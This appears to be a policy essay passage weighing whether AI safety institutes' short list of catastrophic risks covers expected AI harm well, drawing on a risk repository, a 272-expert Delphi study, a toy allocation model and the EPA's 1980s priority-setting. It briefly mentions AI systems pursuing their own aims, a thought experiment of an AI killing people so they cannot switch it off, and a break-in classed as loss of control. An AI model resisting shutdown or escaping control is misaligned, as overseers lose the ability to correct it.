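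Nobody seems to have collected such figures, and they would be hard to interpret, because countries that found institutes differ from those that do not. But much of the raw data is public, including regulators' staff numbers and enforcement cases and parliaments' timetables. Hung and colleagues have already sorted American federal documents by risk, but they report only totals for the six years. Counting the documents by month would show whether mentions of discrimination and privacy fell after the spring of 2023, and whether they rose again when attention to catastrophe declined. It would help to count enacted laws separately, since some took well over a year to pass and would show any effect late.

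Budget negotiations would provide more direct evidence of displacement than any count. Ministries reject funding bids every year and usually record why. If a ministry refused a bid from an equality or data protection regulator and noted that the AI safety institute had taken the available funds, that would be a documented case of displacement. Refusals explained only by general cuts would be evidence against it.

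An experiment could fill part of the remaining gap by briefing officials on either catastrophic AI risk or an unrelated subject, then asking them to divide a fixed budget between AI weapons tests, discrimination cases, privacy enforcement and unrelated items such as road repairs. The fixed budget would force officials to make trade-offs that Hoes and Gilardi's participants did not have to make when rating outcomes. If the extra money for weapons tests came from road repairs, the result would undermine the most important premise of the distraction argument, that attention to catastrophic risk takes resources away from present AI harms.

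## Whether a narrow agenda covers risk well

Even if the institutes' work on catastrophe took nothing away from work on present harms, a short list of risks could still be a poor use of their staff. Whether it is depends on how much harm the list leaves out and whether someone else is dealing with it.

Risk coverage is the share of total expected harm from AI that some public body is reducing. Expected harm is a harm's size multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of an event that kills 100,000 people counts as 1,000 deaths. Coverage depends on breadth (how many risks a body works on), depth (how much of each risk its work removes) and weight (each risk's share of the total expected harm).

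Suppose engineered epidemics made up 70% of the expected harm from AI, hacking 20% and biased hiring 10%. An institute that halved the expected harm from epidemics and ignored the rest would cut the total by 35%, while one that reduced all three by a tenth would cut it by only 10%. If the shares for epidemics and biased hiring were swapped, the first institute would cut the total by only 5%, and the second would still cut it by 10%.

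When one public body leaves out a risk, another part of the government may still cover it. If tribunals dealt well with biased hiring, an institute could ignore it with little harm. The worst gaps are in risks that no public body is clearly responsible for, such as job loss and concentration of power.

### Counting risks

Measuring an agenda's breadth requires a longer list of risks than any institute's. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) drew 1,725 entries from 74 existing classifications of AI risk. It sorted 87% of the entries into seven domains and 24 subdomains, ranging from discrimination and privacy to weapons, environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems. The average classification covered 8 of the 24 subdomains and the broadest covered 20, so short lists are normal even among people who set out to classify AI risks in general. Only 7% of the classifications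 included risks from many AI systems interacting, and 3% included AI welfare.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) uses the 24 subdomains to measure the breadth of OpenAI's safety framework. The April 2025 version provided for systematic testing in three subdomains and some research in another three. There were gaps even in the three with systematic testing. For instance, OpenAI planned to test whether its models help people make chemical and biological weapons, but not whether they help make autonomous weapons or high explosives.

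A government's coverage of AI risk looks much broader when its documents are taken together. The 684 federal documents that Hung and colleagues studied mention 23 of the 24 subdomains at least once, and for 22 of them at least one document describes measures. Only AI welfare never appears. But these counts overstate the coverage, because a single detailed document is enough for a subdomain to count. Only one document gives detailed coverage to the concentration of power, one to interacting AI systems, and two to environmental harm.

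Because Slattery and colleagues could not record how likely or severe each risk is, or how risks affect one another, the scheme also counts an engineered plague and a loss of respect for human artists as one subdomain each out of 24. Some subdomains are very wide. "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" includes both a state's programme of armed drones and a teenager with a hacking tool, and an institute that tested chatbots for chemistry alone would get credit for covering all of it. Others overlap. A model that can design a virus fits under both weapons and "dangerous capabilities", so an institute with one biology team could get credit for two subdomains. The subdomains also do not identify who is harmed. Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, but fewer than 30% of the federal documents in each of the seven domains mention finance.

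### What 272 experts thought

Weights for AI risks are harder to find than lists of them. The largest attempt to estimate weights is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which used the Delphi method. Experts answer separately and anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. It involved 272 people from 37 countries with professional or research experience of AI risk, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

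For each risk within their expertise, the participants divided 100 points between five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030, so 20 points on "catastrophic" meant a 20% chance of a catastrophe. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or an equivalent harm such as the global collapse of democracy. Participants did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

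The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity. Its last column shows whether Britain, the United States and the EU treat each one as a priority.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations | Priority for the institutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | yes |
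| Competitive dynamics, or racing between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | no |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | yes |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | no, though it is among the EU's examples |
| False information, spread unintentionally | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% | no |

Under business as usual, the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None fell below 5%. The estimate for AI systems pursuing their own aims, the central concern of the institutes' work on loss of control, fell from about 17% to 9%.

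The institutes therefore prioritise two of the panel's top five risks, the two with the highest chance of catastrophe, and mostly leave out the other three. The American centre follows the AI race, but its mandate is to help the United States win it. The institutes' priorities also omit three of the five risks that stayed above 10% even with mitigations, though the British institute plans to study the labour market.

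### How far to trust the panel

There are good reasons to think these numbers are too high. The participants specialise in AI risk and many volunteered, so they are probably more worried than other people who know AI well. They are not trained forecasters, and research on long-range forecasting has found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled forecasters do. About four-fifths of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, although one of those tournaments set its threshold at 800 million deaths instead of one million.

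The ranking is less reliable than it looks in the table. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so a different group rated each one, from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. If experts tend to think their own field is especially dangerous, every score is inflated, but not necessarily by the same amount. The average severities of the top five risks differ by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

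The 18 figures of 10% or more also cannot be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe. Treating them as independent risks of exactly 10% would give about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the figures this way. They did not ask about the combined chance, and the risks are probably correlated, because a successful engineered attack, for example, would count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

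The biggest problem with using the study to judge the institutes is its scale, which counts both a loss of $100 billion and the death of a billion people as catastrophic. The chances of catastrophe for the top five risks range from 12.8% to 21.5%, which, taken as weights, would favour a fairly even spread of effort. But if false information is more likely to cause the financial loss and an engineered virus is more likely to cause the deaths, the weights would be very uneven, and the panel's answers could not show this.

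Defenders of the short list have to believe something like this. The belief is reasonable for an engineered epidemic, since germs spread and can kill far more people than a market crash. It is less obviously right for chemical weapons, or for cyberattacks, which do mostly financial damage. It is also unclear how to count a permanent dictatorship that uses AI to watch everyone, which Saeri and colleagues suggest might belong alongside a disaster that killed more than 100 million people.

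### Dividing ten units of effort

A simple model shows how much the weights matter. Suppose there are three risks, and an institute has 10 units of effort to divide between them. If risk *i* accounts for *w* points out of 100 of expected harm and gets *x* units of effort, then

harm avoided = the sum, over the three risks, of w(1 − e^(−0.3x)).

The first unit of effort spent on any risk removes about 26% of its harm, and each further unit removes about 26% of what is left. The rate of 0.3 behind these percentages is invented, and real risks would differ in how easily effort reduces them. What follows depends only on the diminishing returns.

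If the weights are 60, 30 and 10, the best split is about 6.1, 3.8 and 0.1. It leaves the same amount of harm, about 9.6 points, in each of the three risks, so moving effort between them would gain nothing. The third risk starts at 10 points, so it needs hardly any effort. This split avoids 71 points of harm, while an equal split would avoid 63.

If the institute has misjudged the weights and they are really 40, 30 and 30, its concentrated split avoids only 55 points. An equal split would still avoid 63, close to the maximum possible.

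Concentrating loses about as many points if the uneven weights are wrong as it gains if they are right. If the institute had to choose between the concentrated split and the equal one, it would therefore need to be slightly more than 50% sure of the uneven weights before concentrating. If it thinks the two sets of weights are equally likely, it should instead plan for their average, 50, 30 and 20, which means a split of about 4.9, 3.2 and 1.9. That avoids 69 points if the uneven weights are right and 62 if the equal ones are, which is 2 fewer than the concentrated split in the first case and 7 more in the second.

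According to Saeri and colleagues, the risk-management standard ISO 31000 recommends effort in proportion to expected harm, which would lead to a similar compromise. An institute that followed this rule with weights of 60, 30 and 10 would spend 6, 3 and 1 units of effort. It would avoid 70 points if those weights were right and 59 if they were really 40, 30 and 30.

Work by other public bodies can completely change whether a narrow agenda covers risk well. The table shows the total harm avoided when another body, such as an equality regulator, also works on the third risk.

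| True weights | Other body's effort on the third risk | Concentrated split | Equal split | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 30, 10 | none | 71 | 63 | 71 |
| 40, 30, 30 | none | 55 | 63 | 64 |
| 40, 30, 30 | 1 unit | 63 | 66 | 67 |
| 40, 30, 30 | 4 units | 75 | 71 | 76 |

If the regulator does 4 units of work, the institute's concentration is almost ideal even though it got the weights wrong. If the regulator does only 1 unit, the equal split is better. The two do equally well at about 2 units, a fifth of the institute's own effort. So an institute can safely leave discrimination to a regulator only if the regulator does a fair amount of work on AI.

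### The case for a short list

The best-known reason to concentrate on extreme risks comes from the philosopher Huw Price, who argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before it is safe to ignore. Price's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew. NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the chance was nearer 1 in 100. The night before the launch, managers overruled engineers who warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a very rough upper limit on the risk to accept from a technology that might cause human extinction.

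The usual objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and the Delphi panel's figures support that even if they are ten times too high. The principle is therefore a good reason for governments to take loss of control seriously. But it applies to any possible catastrophe, including an irreversible concentration of power, so it does not justify leaving that out. Price does not use it to exclude risks either, and wants the same community to deal with both near and distant ones.

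A better argument for narrowing is that an institute may have to spend a lot on a risk before it achieves anything, whereas the model assumed that the first unit of effort does the most good. To test for dangerous biology, for example, an institute needs biologists with security clearance and somewhere to keep secrets. Suppose the first 2 units spent on any risk buy only preparation. An equal split among three risks then avoids only 33 points, whatever the weights. If the institute drops the third risk and divides its effort between the other two, it avoids 56 points when the weights are 60, 30 and 10, and still avoids 41 when they are really 40, 30 and 30.

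When start-up costs are high, concentrating on a few risks can work better than spreading effort evenly across many, even if those few are the wrong ones. These costs depend on how much can be reused from one risk to the next. Access to models, computing power and engineers who can build tests are useful for almost any risk, while a secure biology laboratory is useful for few risks outside biology. The case for a short list is therefore stronger against adding a risk that needs its own specialists, such as environmental harm, than against testing a model for discrimination by swapping names.

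Defenders also argue that the institutes work on risks that others neglect. This is true of loss of control but not of cyberattack, and choosing risks consistently by neglect would produce a different list. Concentration of power appears in 21 of the 684 federal documents, the loss of value of human work and creativity in 16, and interacting AI systems in 9.

A defender could reply that risks are sometimes neglected because nobody knows what to do about them. Testing a chatbot can't reduce the concentration of power, for which the useful tools are probably competition law and taxes. The Delphi panel thought that practical efforts would reduce the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by more than two-fifths. But it expected the same effort to bring a larger reduction for racing between developers, from 17% to 7%, and no institute works on that. Saeri and colleagues add that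 larger falls may just reflect higher starting points, and they did not ask which measures would work.

### Disasters that build up slowly

The arguments above depend on weighing each risk separately. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that AI could also cause a catastrophe through many smaller harms that build up and make one another worse.

Kasirzadeh calls the usual picture of AI catastrophe "decisive". In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, for example, people tell a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as possible, and it kills them so they cannot switch it off. In the alternative, "accumulative" picture, AI causes a series of disruptions. None threatens civilisation by itself, but together they gradually weaken the systems that societies need to recover. Eventually an event that a healthier society would have survived causes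 an irreversible collapse.

The paper illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a few companies own most of the AI. Forged videos are so common that people no longer agree on basic facts. Governments use AI to watch their citizens, who have stopped trusting them. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments cannot organise a response because nobody believes them. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

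One objection Kasirzadeh considers is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. This reply is only half convincing, because the pandemic is evidence that shocks spread but not that they are irreversible. The world recovered, partly because scientists and manufacturers in many countries could work together on vaccines.

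The other objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is real, so a theory that left it out would be simpler but less accurate. Kasirzadeh also proposes monitoring for early warning signs and simulating how harms interact. These measures would help, but they do not yet let a government estimate how likely such a collapse is.

The theory is still a problem for a narrow agenda, because it makes the weight of each risk depend partly on how that risk affects others. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a huge attack on power grids. It would do 10 units of harm in a country with trusted institutions and 100 in a country without them, and there is a 30% chance that AI will have destroyed that trust by then. The expected harm is 0.1 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100) = 3.7 units. Halving the chance of the attack would prevent 1.85 units of expected harm.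 Halving the chance that trust collapses would prevent 1.35, nearly three-quarters as much. Work on threats to trust, such as surveillance or forged videos, would therefore prevent a good deal of catastrophic harm, but an institute that sorts risks into "catastrophic" and "other" would probably class it as "other".

But the disaster in Kasirzadeh's own story begins with a cyberattack, a risk every institute works on. An institute that prevented the attack would have prevented this collapse without needing to understand why the society was fragile. However, a financial crash or an ordinary war, for example, could have triggered the collapse instead.

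Some of the institutes' methods also suit sudden disasters better than gradual harms. Chin describes the danger from chemical and biological weapons as "linear": a malicious person gets help from one model, makes a weapon and releases it. Testers can check in a laboratory whether a model gives that help. No test of a model would show political upheaval caused by mass unemployment, because the upheaval is an indirect effect.

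Kasirzadeh proposes central oversight of the most advanced AI, alongside many sector bodies that watch for smaller harms and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for trouble that could spread between banks. An AI safety institute that studies only a few risks would fit into that system quite well, but most governments have the central oversight without the sector bodies.

### Risks that nobody listed

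A short list can also be wrong because it omits a risk nobody has thought of. The Delphi study cannot reveal such a gap, because experts rated only the 24 subdomains that Slattery and colleagues had taken from existing classifications. Even one of those, AI welfare, did not fit the scale of harm, which covered only harm to people, property and the environment. Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main figures and warned that its low score did not mean it was unimportant.

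Few risk classifications mentioned interacting AI systems before the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in can fairly be classed as both a cyberattack and a loss of control, which were already on the institutes' list, but tests of single agents would not have revealed it.

A list of 24 risks can still miss one, as a list of 4 can. Paying some staff to look for new risks would probably work better than lengthening the list. In the model, setting aside 1 of the 10 units for this would reduce the harm avoided from 71 points to 68 if the search found nothing. Both the EU Code's list and the British institute's allow additions.

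### The EPA's unfinished business

American environmental policy offers a precedent for checking an agency's agenda against expert opinion. In 1986 Lee Thomas, head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked 75 of its staff to compare 31 environmental problems. According to the encyclopedia entry *Comparative Risk*, they looked separately at cancer, other illnesses, damage to nature, and effects on welfare such as poor visibility or acid rain damage to statues. In their report, *Unfinished Business* (1987), they concluded that the agency's priorities were "more closely aligned with public opinion than with our estimated risks".

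GAO, Congress's audit office, later pointed out the mismatch. Hazardous waste sites, which the staff considered a fairly low risk, got far more public attention and federal money than indoor air pollution and pesticides, which they considered more dangerous. The staff also put global warming among the higher risks, though the public was not very worried about it at the time.

This looks like strong support for letting experts set the agenda, but the staff pointed out that some problems may have been low risks *because* the agency worked on them. If an agency cleaned up waste sites and then moved the money elsewhere, the danger could return. Similarly, if companies' safeguards kept people from building weapons with AI, the remaining danger would look small, but an institute would be wrong to conclude that its tests of those safeguards were unnecessary.

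William Reilly, the next head of the EPA, wanted a second opinion. Illinois Municipal Review (1990) reports that a committee of 45 experts, mostly scientists, reviewed the data and rankings again. Reilly also looked beyond the size of the problems, asking senior managers which actions would reduce the biggest ones most. The result was the EPA Science Advisory Board's *Reducing Risk* (1990), which recommended that the agency focus on the greatest opportunities to reduce risk. The model's best split likewise puts the next unit of effort wherever it removes the most harm.

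Critics objected that the data were poor and that experts could not easily weigh a case of cancer against a dead lake. They also argued that the public may care about things that a count of expected deaths leaves out, such as whether people chose to run a risk and whether the same neighbourhoods always suffer. Routledge's *Worst Things First*, a book on the dispute, concluded that quantitative risk assessment had surprising limitations as a way to fine-tune policy, and that strong political and social forces opposed making it the only guide. People who wanted every environmental protection to pass a cost-benefit test also used the 1987 report to support their case, although that was not its purpose.

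All these objections apply at least as strongly to AI. The EPA's staff could use pollution measurements and disease records, while the Delphi panel was mostly estimating events that have never happened. A ranking that put discrimination near the bottom would also help anyone who wanted to stop enforcing anti-discrimination law.

The EPA's agenda followed the public more closely than it followed the experts, whereas the institutes' agenda is closer to the experts. Experts put weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities near the top, while American voters respond most to messages about jobs and children. If the institutes' list is wrong, it is more likely because they listened to too few kinds of expert than because they followed the public too closely. The Delphi panel included people who work on discrimination, labour and the environment as well as security, and several of the risks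 it rated highest are missing from the institutes' priorities.

The EPA could not easily act on what it learned. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*, blamed detailed laws, political and public pressure, bureaucratic habits, and poor data. GAO also blamed the laws, because about a dozen statutes, each with its own standards and philosophy, determined what the agency worked on and left it little freedom to move money from a small risk to a large one.

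AI safety institutes are younger and have more freedom. Britain and the United States have both changed their institutes' lists of risks without a new law. That flexibility can be used badly, but it also makes mistakes easier to correct. The bill to write the American centre into law would make its future more secure. If Congress also named the risks the centre must study, it would fix how much weight each risk gets before anyone had estimated this well.
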